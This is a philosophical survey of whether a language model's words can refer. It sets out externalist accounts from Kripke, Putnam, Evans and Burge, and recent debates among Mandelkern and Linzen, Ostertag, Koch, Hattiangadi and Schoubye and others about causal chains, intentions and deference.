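Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, separate form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to convey, such as wanting somebody to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Another relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. Because text contains only the expressions, Bender and Koller conclude that no system can learn M or C from any amount of text alone.

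Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus who is brilliant at statistics but has never seen anything on the islands taps the cable and, over time, learns to predict how B will answer A. Then he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. He manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in similar conversations. But when a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has nothing useful to say. GPT-2, a model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

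As a prediction about behaviour, the story has dated badly. A current chatbot would give A sensible advice about the sticks and could probably improve the catapult. Bender and Koller did allow that photographs or records of successful conversations might supply some of what text lacks, and many current models learn from more than bare text. But good advice doesn't settle what the words in it refer to, since both twin models would give the same advice. The sceptical argument about reference goes like this:

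1. A model trained on text alone receives only form.
2. Form does not determine reference, because the same string could stand for one thing, for another, or for nothing.
3. So nothing the model receives can make its words refer to one thing and not another.

Bender and Koller's own conclusion is slightly different, because it is about what a system can *learn*. An octopus that couldn't pick out a coconut has failed to learn what "coconut" refers to. But the word it sends down the cable could still refer to coconuts, just as Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't pick one out.

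### Ants, Luke and Izzy

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) reject the first premise. Suppose ants at a picnic happen to walk in a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel was the one who proved this, but the ants haven't said anything.

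Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because it came to him through a series of earlier uses that leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen call this the word's natural history, and the ants' pattern has no such history. Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, because he has hardly any. He has read only one sentence about Peano, which said that Peano proved the theorem in 1931. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He may assume that people at the time called the man "Peano", but even that could be false, since we can imagine that everybody called both men "Georg Kreisel" and that later writers renamed them.

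Their reply to the sceptic then has four steps:

1. What makes a person's word refer to something is the word's natural history, and not the person's beliefs about the thing, experience of it or ability to recognise it.
2. The text that models learn from consists of words that people used to refer to things, so those words have natural histories.
3. A natural history can fix what a word refers to even if the user has no access to that history.
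4. So if a model's use of "Peano" continues the history in the right way, it refers to Peano.

Kripke's and Putnam's cases support the first step. Luke's case supports the third, since he would trace his word back to the wrong man if asked. The second is hard to deny for text that people wrote, but some training text now comes from other models, and we would also have to ask whether the words in that text inherit reference.

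Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is conditional, and they don't claim to have shown that the condition holds. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, they said outright that the key question is whether a model is part of a linguistic community whose uses of "Peano" trace back to Peano. In the published version, they ask whether the model's use has the right kind of chain behind it, but belonging to the speech community is still the main way of having one. They think models might belong because chatbots talk and interact in ordinary-looking ways, which makes them seem more like Luke than like the ants.

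That is weak evidence, as a case from two of their critics shows. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, imagine a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences, which turns out as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think its fluency would obviously have no philosophical significance. They mean this as an objection, but Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because ant trails have no natural history for the model to continue. The case does weaken the appeal to ordinary-looking talk, since this model's talk would look ordinary too.

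Mandelkern and Linzen also consider reasons for excluding models from the community. One is that members may have to draw the inferences that other members draw, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Models should be able to meet this requirement, since they are good at connecting words. Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to preserve a name's reference is a more serious obstacle, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can meet it.

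Mandelkern and Linzen argue that we don't need intentions to settle what a model's ambiguous words mean. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", we can usually tell from the surrounding text whether it means the fruit or the bird. They add that in BERT, an early language model from Google, the internal vectors for an ambiguous word form a separate cluster for each sense. This helps us choose between two senses that we already understand, but not decide whether "water" is about H₂O or XYZ, because the twins' vectors would form identical clusters.

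They close with the example of Izzy, who has been shut in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, shows him text and sends his replies. He learns to use it, and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably say that Izzy has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano. If so, the sceptic can't deny that a model's words refer merely because the model has never seen or touched anything. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out. Someone who thinks that reference requires wants and intentions can accept that Izzy refers to Peano and still deny that a model does.

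### Water and oxygen

Gary Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), attacks the first step of the reply, that a word's natural history makes it refer. He calls this naive externalism to distinguish it from Kripke's view, which also requires the people in the chain to have the right intentions. He grants that Mandelkern and Linzen say only that natural history "may suffice".

Ostertag's argument depends on a theory of explanation, according to which asking why something happened means asking why it happened instead of something else. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only about one in ten of them. We can explain why John got paresis and José and Maryan didn't by pointing out that only John had untreated syphilis. This is a good explanation even though most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis. According to the philosopher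 Peter Lipton, an explanation of why P and not Q has to cite a difference of this kind.

Natural history passes this test for Putnam's case. Why does "water" on Earth refer to H₂O and not to XYZ? Because there is H₂O in the history of the word and no XYZ. But why does it refer to H₂O and not to oxygen? Every drop of water that anybody ever pointed at, drank or named contained oxygen, so oxygen is in the history as well. Citing the history no longer gives a difference. Ostertag tries several repairs:

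| "Water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen because | Ostertag's objection |
|---|---|
| our use of the word traces back to H₂O | It traces back to oxygen too, and so does any naming ceremony at the start of the chain. |
| we defer to chemists, who tend to say "water" when H₂O is present | Whenever H₂O is present, oxygen is present. |
| we defer to chemists, who say "water" only when pure H₂O is present | Chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure. |
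| we defer to chemists' scientific talk, in which they say "water" only when pure H₂O is present | We would have to defer to exactly those uses, and scientific usage varies as well. |

Deferring to the whole community doesn't help, because the community can't defer to itself. Ostertag quotes the philosopher of chemistry Michael Weisberg on how scientific usage varies. A chemist who asks for more warm water for a water bath will accept the normal mixture of isotopes, but the same request during an isotope-sensitive experiment means something stricter. Ostertag concludes that even among chemists "water" does not refer to a single chemical kind.

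An externalist who has explained why "water" refers to H₂O could reply that they may not also have to explain why it doesn't refer to each alternative a critic names. Ostertag answers that once everyone knows the word also traces back to oxygen, "because it traces back to H₂O" doesn't explain anything. He seems right.

A better answer than any in the table is to look at what speakers accept as water and what they refuse. The repairs rely on what is nearby when chemists say "water", which is odd, since people often say it when there is no water around. Air and sand contain plenty of oxygen, but nobody calls them water. Long before anyone had heard of oxygen, a person who pointed at a glass and said "this is water" would have accepted a second glass of the same liquid and refused a jar of air. This is close to Putnam's own account, on which water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff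 we point to. It also works for Weisberg's chemists, who may disagree about isotopes from one experiment to the next but would all refuse to call a cylinder of oxygen water.

This answer relies on people's ability to tell things apart, which naive externalism was supposed to do without, but only for the people who established what "water" refers to. Luke can use "Peano" without being able to recognise Peano, and the answer gives no reason to demand more of a model. Ostertag has shown that a bare causal chain is not enough to give a word its reference in the first place, for humans or models, but not that a model can't inherit a reference people have already fixed. He accepts that nothing in principle would prevent this if models had the right intentions or if reference didn't require deference, though he doubts that either condition holds. The main remaining difficulty is therefore the transmission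 of reference.

### A name that moved from the mainland to an island

A well-known example from Gareth Evans shows how the transmission of reference can go wrong. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) tells it in slightly simplified form. "Madagascar" was once the name of a part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors and intended to use it as they did, but he somehow came to believe that the place was an island. His readers took the name from him, also intending to preserve its reference, and mapmakers drew a large island called Madagascar off the east coast of Africa. Today the name refers to the island. On the simple causal theory, it should still refer to the mainland, because an unbroken chain of uses leads back there and everyone in the chain meant to keep the reference the same.

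The real history is messier, and *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess, 2014) dates the decisive shift to the 16th century. In Michaelson's simplified version, a storm or some other accident takes the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias off course around 1500. He reaches the island and calls it "Madagascar" because his map shows an island of that name. Michaelson argues that Dias started a new chain without meaning to. Whether an utterance starts a new chain or is just a mistake can depend on what happens later. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" was the first instance of scat partly because other singers took it up. Similarly, Dias's mistake became a naming because people went on using "Madagascar" to coordinate their thoughts and actions about that island.

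If Michaelson is right, tracing a name back to its first bearer isn't enough to work out what a model's word refers to. One also has to find out where the name's reference shifted, and the evidence may include events after the model's training ended. A model could even cause such a shift, as Polo did. Suppose a chatbot calls one village by another's name, and travellers and mapmakers follow it. The name might eventually refer to the village the chatbot misnamed, even though the chatbot only repeated a muddle in its training text.

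Evans later distinguished the producers of a name from its consumers. Producers can recognise the person or thing named, and they add new information to what the community associates with the name. Consumers pick up that information and use the name without having met its bearer. Everybody alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle". Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that language models are consumers of all names. Their flexible answers about a name show that they have taken in what people associate with it, but they depend on people who have met the bearer. A consumer still uses the name in the full sense, so a model's words can refer.

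Evans thought that users of a name must also intend to take part in a particular naming practice, and Grindrod drops this condition. That makes it easier for models to qualify as consumers, but it leaves less to connect them with a particular practice. The information a model has taken in can't make that connection alone, because the twin models store exactly the same information about "water". Only their producers differ, since one set has been drinking H₂O and the other XYZ. So the consumer view explains how the twins could differ in reference, if learning from a community's text is enough to make a model a consumer of that community's words.

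Grindrod draws on Ruth Millikan's account of meaning to supply this connection without intentions. On her account, people keep reproducing a word because doing so serves both speakers and hearers, and a particular use is meaningful if it belongs to that line of reproduction. The ants' pattern does not belong, because the usefulness of "Peano" played no part in producing it. A model, by contrast, writes a word where people would have written it, and people wrote it there because it served a purpose, so that purpose helps explain the model's output. Grindrod admits that the explanation works differently in people, who don't learn a word by analysing billions of examples of its use. Whether this difference matters is unclear, but the account doesn't depend on how ordinary the model sounds, so a model trained on accidental ant trails would fail Millikan's test however well it wrote.

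### Words with nothing at the start of the chain

Almost all these examples involve names, such as "Peano" and "Madagascar", or words for natural kinds, such as "water". Baggio and Murphy accept a version of Mandelkern and Linzen's claim for these words, partly for a practical reason. If "Peano" in a model's output referred to nobody, we couldn't call a biography of Peano written by the model false. But they object that most words aren't like this. They say that the histories of words such as "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" end in human concepts, not in things in the world. The reference of "here" and "now" depends on where and when the speaker is, and it isn't obvious where a language model is.

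The complaint is right that Mandelkern and Linzen have shown only so much, but externalism could still help explain the other words. As in Burge's arthritis case, a community's standards might fix what its members mean by "democracy" even if there is no object at the end of a causal chain. But a model would then need a relation to those standards, and a history of uses may not be enough to give it one.

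More fundamentally, Baggio and Murphy deny that words refer at all. They follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that people use words to refer, and they think models lack the mental structures needed to do this. They suggest replacing reference with *aboutness*. On this view, a model's summary of physics papers is about electrons because it has the subject matter it would have had if a human had written it. This lets us call the summary true or false without saying that the model refers to anything. But it doesn't avoid externalism, because what a human's text about "water" is about depends on whether the human lived on Earth or Twin Earth.

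### Names with no history

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), describe a way for words to inherit reference that doesn't require membership of any community. They start from the idea that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, is a technology for passing on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare, because the person who originally wrote it was referring to him. They call this derivative reference.

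Models also write new sentences, and copying single words isn't enough to make a sentence meaningful. A program that picked words at random from a library might happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would be a copy of a meaningful original, but Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence would be a meaningless fluke. By contrast, a program that takes human sentences and swaps the names might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, so it must be meaningful. It has meaning because the program reliably preserves the structure of the sentences it starts from.

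They think that language models do something similar with intelligibility. A sentence is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. A model trained on intelligible text produces more of it, but would produce gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish. So a model's new sentences can derive their meaning from the text it was trained on.

None of this helps when the name is new. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This sounds like Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to him. But nobody in the training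 text had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the name couldn't have inherited that reference. In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes it using those names, so the things named are new too.

They consider four places where human intentions might supply the missing reference:

- **The people who gave feedback in training.** Their judgements may have tied the model's words to human goals. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such feedback could do the naming task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
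- **The builders.** A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model to measure the probabilities of sentences. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
- **The user.** Someone who asks for a new name may intend it to refer to whoever best fits the description. But a machine that generates random prompts could hit on the same request by chance, and the answer would seem to refer just as well.
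- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising of the four. Cappelen and Dever have proposed that we should interpret an output in whatever way gives its reader the most knowledge. But if a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, and the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

Most of these replies depend on a judgement that the new name would refer even without the human intention in question, and that judgement is shakier than the one about Luke. The facts given about Marion Starlight also fit Saint-Just fairly well, since he sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined with him. If no person and no state of the model settled which man the name was for, it isn't clear that the name referred to either. The picture is a better case because the drawing and its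 labels are both in the conversation, so anyone can check which part a label goes with without tracing anything back through the training text.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have intentions after all. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions across many situations and is easy to use. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground is a bad explanation, because we have no independent way to predict when the apple will want to. Saying that a model believes Lu is a professor of French history is a much better one, because it lets us predict that the model will say Lu reads French and holds office hours, which would be far too difficult to work out from the weights. If models have intentions in this undemanding sense,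 they can introduce names as people do, by intending a word to stand for something. Lederman and Mahowald treat the new names as some evidence, but not proof, that models have such intentions. People who reject interpretationism will want to know what makes a model's state an intention, beyond its usefulness in explaining behaviour.

Anyone who denies that models have intentions can either look for a new theory of how names begin, one that doesn't require the namer to have intentions, or deny that the new names a model introduces refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the second option, which would still let most of a model's words inherit reference from human writers. But it implies that when a model labels the parts of its own drawing and then describes them correctly, the labels don't name anything.

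## Whether reference needs intentions or deference

Kripke requires anyone who learns a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. A language model may have no intentions. If so, it seems to fail Kripke's condition with every name it produces, even when a causal chain connects the name in its training text to the thing named.

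Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names in their output still refer. The assumption makes his claim harder to defend. He leaves aside whether the models themselves refer to anything.

### What a speaker has to intend, and when

Kripke's condition doesn't say exactly what the speaker has to intend, or whether the intention has to be there at every later use. Koch approaches both questions through Martha, who has heard only one thing about Barack Obama, a conspiracy theorist's false claim that he was not born in the United States. Like Luke with "Peano", she can still use the name to refer to him, so any condition that Martha fails is too strong. Koch's verdicts on the options are these:

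| The speaker must have | On learning the name | At each later use |
|---|---|---|
| an intention to refer to a particular person | Too strong, because the learner may not know who the person is | Too strong, for the same reason |
| an intention to refer to whoever others mean by the name | Plausible for humans | Too strong, because people mostly use names automatically |
| no intention to use the name differently | Too weak, because something must link the new use to the old ones | Enough |

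So a speaker has to do something to pick up a name, but after that the name keeps its reference by default, and the speaker doesn't have to renew the original intention with every use. Jens Kipper and Zeynep Soysal object that this kind of view gives people control over a word only when they first meet it. Koch replies that a speaker can change a name's reference at any time by deciding to. The aardvark owner, for example, could have talked about the emperor for years before buying the pet.

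Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch has overlooked implicit intentions, like those that guide walking and eating. Suppose a woman has mentioned Obama several times today, and we ask whether she meant to refer to anyone. If she said she had no such intention at all, we would start to doubt that she had been talking about Obama, even though she had no contrary intention either. But her answer would be so odd that we would probably suspect her of reciting or joking, and so of having some other intention.

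### Training in place of an intention

Koch's argument about models then runs as follows:

1. Kripke requires an intention in order to secure continuity between earlier uses of a name and the new speaker's uses.
2. Anything else that secures this continuity can do the same job.
3. Training secures it, because engineers build models to use words as the training texts use them.
4. So a name in a model's output keeps the reference it had in those texts.

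Green doubts the third step, arguing that people don't learn words by computing statistics over enormous amounts of text, and that a model that has never seen a beach ball can't call one red in the way a sighted person can. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that his claim is about what engineers build models to do, even if the models do it very differently from people. He adds that people need an intention because they are free to abandon a practice, while models are not free agents and continue the practices in their training text.

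That isn't quite right. If the aardvark's owner tells a chatbot that the pet is called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat, the chatbot will suggest termites, and its "Napoleon" presumably refers to the aardvark. The model has stopped using the name for the emperor without intending to, because it follows the usage in its prompt. Koch can accept this, since the owner's intention explains the new reference. But it means that training doesn't permanently tie a name to one bearer.

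Green offers an alternative that does not rely on the causal theory. It uses J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, roughly an utterance that is sensitive to the grammar of its words. Someone can repeat the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("the dog barks") without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs, but dust that happens to settle in the shape of those letters contains no words. Models are plainly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

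Koch answers that on Austin's account a person must utter the words *as* belonging to a language, which seems to require an intention after all. For example, a cough that sounds like "go" isn't the word "go". More importantly, grammar can't connect a name with its bearer. If Koch made up the name "Buguhajorishka", and it happened to belong to somebody he had never heard of, he clearly wouldn't have referred to that person.

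Suppose a model invents an author for a book that doesn't exist, and a real person happens to have that name. By Koch's reasoning, the name in the output doesn't refer to that person, since nothing connects the two. If the model had picked up the name from text about the person, the name would have referred to them, and the output could have looked the same. To tell the cases apart, a reader would have to find out where the model got the name.

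Koch extends his argument beyond names to any word that speakers introduce through samples and then apply to anything of the same type. Following Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, he includes social terms such as "money" and "point guard" along with "water" and "tiger". This partly answers Baggio and Murphy's complaint that the causal theory covers few of a model's words, though it still doesn't cover "and" or "must".

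### Bats and boots

Intentions may do more than keep a name attached to its bearer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if somebody intends one. In one example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean that, and on their interpretation she has said something true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though it was not the obvious interpretation.

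Other words raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Even "water boils at 100°C" is true at sea level and false on a high mountain, so someone has to settle which pressure is meant.

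Hattiangadi and Schoubye say a speaker's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English, but is about footwear in Canadian English. Intention has limits, since a speaker can't expect people in Toronto to understand her if she means the car. But any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. If only an intention can determine which language a string belongs to, then without intentions none of a model's words mean anything, including those that look unambiguous.

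These intentions can be very modest. Sita has one concept for bats the animals and another for bats the equipment, and her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in her speaking because of a thought that contains the animal concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even such modest intentions. A model splits text into tokens that may not be meaningful units, and it starts with the same list of numbers for "bat" whichever meaning the writer had in mind. Its training rewards it only for predicting tokens. They conclude that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. They call this *ersatz meaning* and accept that people can gain knowledge from it.

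Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description of models omits that the list of numbers for "bat" is the same only at the start. Later layers change it to fit the surrounding words, which is why BERT's vectors form separate clusters for different senses. If the state that goes with the animal sense causes a model to write "bat", that state looks like an implicit intention by their own definition, unless it fails to be about animals for some other reason. As anotherpanacea observes in *Denotation Without Answerability*, a description of firing neurons doesn't mention intentions, yet people have them. So the fact that a model only manipulates numbers doesn't show that it lacks intentions.

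The cases of ambiguity also prove less than the argument requires. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact of the matter about what "bat" means here. This is hard to believe, since both the question and the rest of the answer are about animals. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can override the context, but not that context settles nothing when there is no intention to override it.

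Green considers a model trained on text about both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate. If neither the conversation nor the sentence favours either man, he accepts that there may be no answer to which one the name refers to. He points out that competent people are sometimes ambiguous without noticing. He also suggests that a model's users can supply some of what it leaves open. For example, "The metal is not warm enough" means one thing to someone keeping a plate of food warm and another to a blacksmith, and each knows which meaning they need.

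Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have a version of the twin models, in which a community speaks English\*, a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, and give the same outputs. They use this against Lederman and Mahowald, who said that a model's new sentences derive their meaning from its training text because the model preserves intelligibility. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if the weights would be the same whatever the text meant, the model is sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany meaning.

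They are right about the weights, but they also accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful. A photocopier isn't sensitive to meaning either, and it would make the same copy of a book in English\* that contained the same letters. So a process can pass on a meaning without being sensitive to it. The remaining dispute is whether a model alters its sources too much to preserve their meaning, as a very careless copyist would.

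### Meaning by design

Koch assumes that training connects a model with people's uses of a name. Samuel Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies this, although he agrees that the names refer. He says that training treats people's internet posts purely as data about which words follow which. He compares this to using his philosophy books to find out how often philosophers write "and", where it would make no difference that Kant and A. J. Ayer were expressing propositions. So on Wheeler's view, a model doesn't join the chains of communication that connect the writers of those posts with the people they named.

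Wheeler thinks the meaning of a system's output comes from its designers. A thermostat's display of "The temperature is 70.3 F" can be true even though the thermostat has no intentions, because its makers designed it to give the temperature. Similarly, engineers designed ChatGPT to produce true and relevant answers. An accidental duplicate of ChatGPT that nobody had designed or trained on human text would produce no truths, just as Davidson's swamp replica would mean nothing by its sounds.

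Part of Wheeler's evidence about training comes from asking ChatGPT how it works. Its answers are a poor guide to this question, and they support both sides. ChatGPT's output in the essay's appendix includes the claim that the words a model generates "inherit their referential networks from human sources", which is close to Koch's view.

Wheeler's comparison with counting is also weaker than it looks. Counting the occurrences of "and" discards almost everything in the books, while a trained model can often repeat or paraphrase what they say. And a process can transmit a text's meaning even if it treats the text as mere data, as a photocopier does when it reproduces a page as a pattern of light and dark.

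The design view also has difficulty with particular names. The engineers behind a chatbot have never heard of most of the people it mentions, so they can't have intended each name to refer to the right person. They did intend the answers to be true, but whether "Peano was Italian" is true depends on who "Peano" refers to. At most, they could have intended the model's names to refer to whatever those names refer to in ordinary use. Reference would then still depend on the people who use the names, and on the chains that Wheeler wanted to do without.

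One of Wheeler's own examples suggests the same thing. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, and each gets automatic messages from Bank of America addressed to "SAMUEL". No employee has either man in mind, yet each message refers to just one of them. Wheeler attributes this to the shared intentions of the bank and its customers. But he also says that he meant himself when he filled in the bank's form and that the computer handled the rest, which sounds very much like a chain of uses passing through a machine.

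Wheeler suggests that a model treats names as descriptions, which would bring back the problem of Gödel and Schmidt. If everything the model had learned about "Gödel" were really true of Schmidt, its name "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt. The model's purpose of giving true answers would even support that interpretation.

### Removing the human parts

Koch and Wheeler both take a theory about people and replace a condition that machines may not meet. This is risky, because a machine will always pass if a critic can drop any condition the machine fails.

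Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend such revisions as a general method. They think externalist theories include features of human life that have nothing to do with meaning as such, and that we should abstract from these to find a pattern that other things could share. Abstracting too little gives a theory that only humans satisfy, while abstracting too much leaves only the nearly empty claim that content depends on some relation to the environment. They call the right level of abstraction between these the "sweet spot".

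Cappelen and Dever illustrate the method with SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that assesses whether loan applicants are high risk. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything to name it, and it has no intention to use a term as others do. But programmers trained it on old cases they had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and scored it on how well it matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training fixes what SmartCredit's outputs refer to, much as naming a baby fixes whom the name refers to.

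Gareth Evans thought that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Cappelen and Dever revise this view to say that a system can denote the "dominant causal source" of a set of information it received in training (quoted in Hattiangadi and Schoubye). Koch makes a similar revision. He notes that information needn't consist of beliefs, since a notebook can store the information that Obama is a former president. For a model, this information could be data about which words occur around a name.

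The details can be worked out in many ways. Suppose a programmer mistakenly labels three customers "high risk", though all three repaid their loans. SmartCredit's output might mean *high risk*, because the programmer intended that, or *high risk or one of these three*, because that is what the labelled cases actually had in common.

The scoring rule may matter as well. Suppose SmartCredit lowers its probability that a customer is high risk from 0.01 to 0.001, when the customer is in fact high risk. Its penalty rises by less than 2% under one common rule, the Brier score, but by 50% under another, log loss. Networks trained under the two rules will therefore make different mistakes, so they may not be tracking the same property. If bitcoin speculators are especially hard to assess, SmartCredit's output might mean *high risk* on one version of the theory and *a bitcoin speculator or otherwise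 high risk* on another.

To choose between versions, Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from Timothy Williamson. Alex believes he can read people's characters in their faces. He looks at Bea and forms several beliefs about her character, all false of her but true of Ceres, a woman in New Zealand. His word "she" obviously refers to Bea, even though more of his beliefs would be true if it referred to Ceres. Williamson explains this by saying that interpretation should maximise knowledge rather than true belief. Alex can know by looking that Bea is in front of him, but he has no way of knowing anything about Ceres. Cappelen and Dever adapt the principle to machines by counting the knowledge of the people interpreting the machine, not the machine's own.

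This principle constrains the method, because people can't gain knowledge from an output under just any interpretation. But it also makes meaning depend on what the users are doing. Cappelen and Dever say that the better interpretation of SmartCredit may depend on whether the bank already refuses to lend to bitcoin speculators. Two banks could then run identical copies of one trained network and get outputs with different meanings. This doesn't follow from Kripke's picture, on which the past chain settles what the outputs mean. Cappelen and Dever accept that many questions about machines may have no answer until people decide how to talk about them, which would leave nothing to verify until then.

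A stricter test would ask what purpose a condition on human reference served, and whether its replacement fully serves that purpose. Koch's proposal mostly passes. Kripke required an intention so that a speaker would continue an existing practice, and training makes models do that most of the time. The principle about dominant causal sources does worse. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a model telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If most of what the model learned about the name came from the boxer Muhammad Ali, the principle implies that the model is talking about the boxer. The obvious repair is to count the conversation as a source alongside the training text, because the model got this use of the name from the customer's records.

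### Deference in a model

Burge's arthritis case suggests that a community's standards can instead fix what a speaker's word refers to. But the speaker in that case only partly understands the word and accepts correction, and it isn't obvious what partial understanding or accepting correction would be in a model.

Current chatbots can define arthritis well, so a model that only half-understands a word would have to be weaker, or the word would have to be rare. Such a model might write mostly true sentences about an ailment but put it in the wrong part of the body. We could describe this as a mistake about that ailment, as we do with the patient. But we interpret the patient this way partly because he has many sensible beliefs that fit together. The small Llama model that contradicted itself about platypuses is harder to interpret this way.

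A chatbot will probably agree if it is told that arthritis affects only the joints, but its agreement is hard to interpret. To count as deferring, it should give more weight to a doctor or a dictionary than to a user who is wrong, which experiments can test. If its parameters are fixed and it keeps no memory of earlier conversations, the correction is also lost when the conversation ends. In any case, Burge didn't think that the correction fixes what the patient in his arthritis example means. The patient's readiness to accept it is evidence that he means what others mean, but it may not be what makes this true.

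Philosophers disagree about whether externalism requires deference. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, argue that deference and externalism are closely related. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, defend a "pure" externalism on which people can share content without deferring to experts or to their community. They regard the deference requirement as a leftover from the theories that externalists rejected, and argue that Burge never imposed it. If they are right, a language model's inability to defer wouldn't by itself stop its words from meaning what ours do.

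If deference does matter, it may not require an intention to defer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, and doesn't know which kind of bat. She later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They grant that "bat" in her report means whatever the first speaker meant, and that Sita may not know what she has reported. They also discuss a version of Luke's case, in which Lucy learns the name "Peano" from a web page. It is enough that Lucy acquired a concept of Peano by reading the page and uses the name to express thoughts containing that concept. She doesn't have to think about deferring to the page's author. So their objection to models is that models lack concepts, not that they fail to form an intention to defer.

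Training resembles deference only up to a point, because it pushes a model towards what people wrote, whether or not an expert would approve. In Green's example, "beg the question" once meant only assuming something that was up for debate, but so many people used it for "raise the question" that it now means that too. While the new use was still a mistake, a deferential speaker would have withdrawn it when corrected. A model trained on text from that time would have reproduced the mistake about as often as people made it. Later tuning can push a model towards correct usage, but then the developers rather than the model are applying the standard.

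If a chatbot writes that someone has arthritis in the thigh, we may be able to say that the sentence is about arthritis and is false, because the chatbot is writing in English and English speakers determine what the words mean. But Burge's argument was about a patient's beliefs. To reach the same conclusion about a model, we would also need to show that it has a belief that the sentence expresses.

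The social relation is in one respect easier to check than the relation to water. The twin models were possible because nobody before 1750 knew what either liquid was made of. Burge's two communities differ in how their doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis", so large collections of their writing would differ too, and models trained on them would have different weights. Engineers could get twin models only by leaving out every passage that shows where in the body arthritis can occur. With ordinary training text, researchers could find out which community's standard the writers followed, but they would still have to show that the model's states are subject to it.

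## What a model's internal states are about

When a chatbot writes "arthritis", the word may refer to arthritis just because the chatbot writes in English. Knowledge also requires an internal state with the right content. In a language model, the obvious candidates are the activations. Suppose a certain pattern of activations appears whenever a model processes a question about boiling water. The pattern is a list of numbers, so something has to make it about water rather than something else or nothing.

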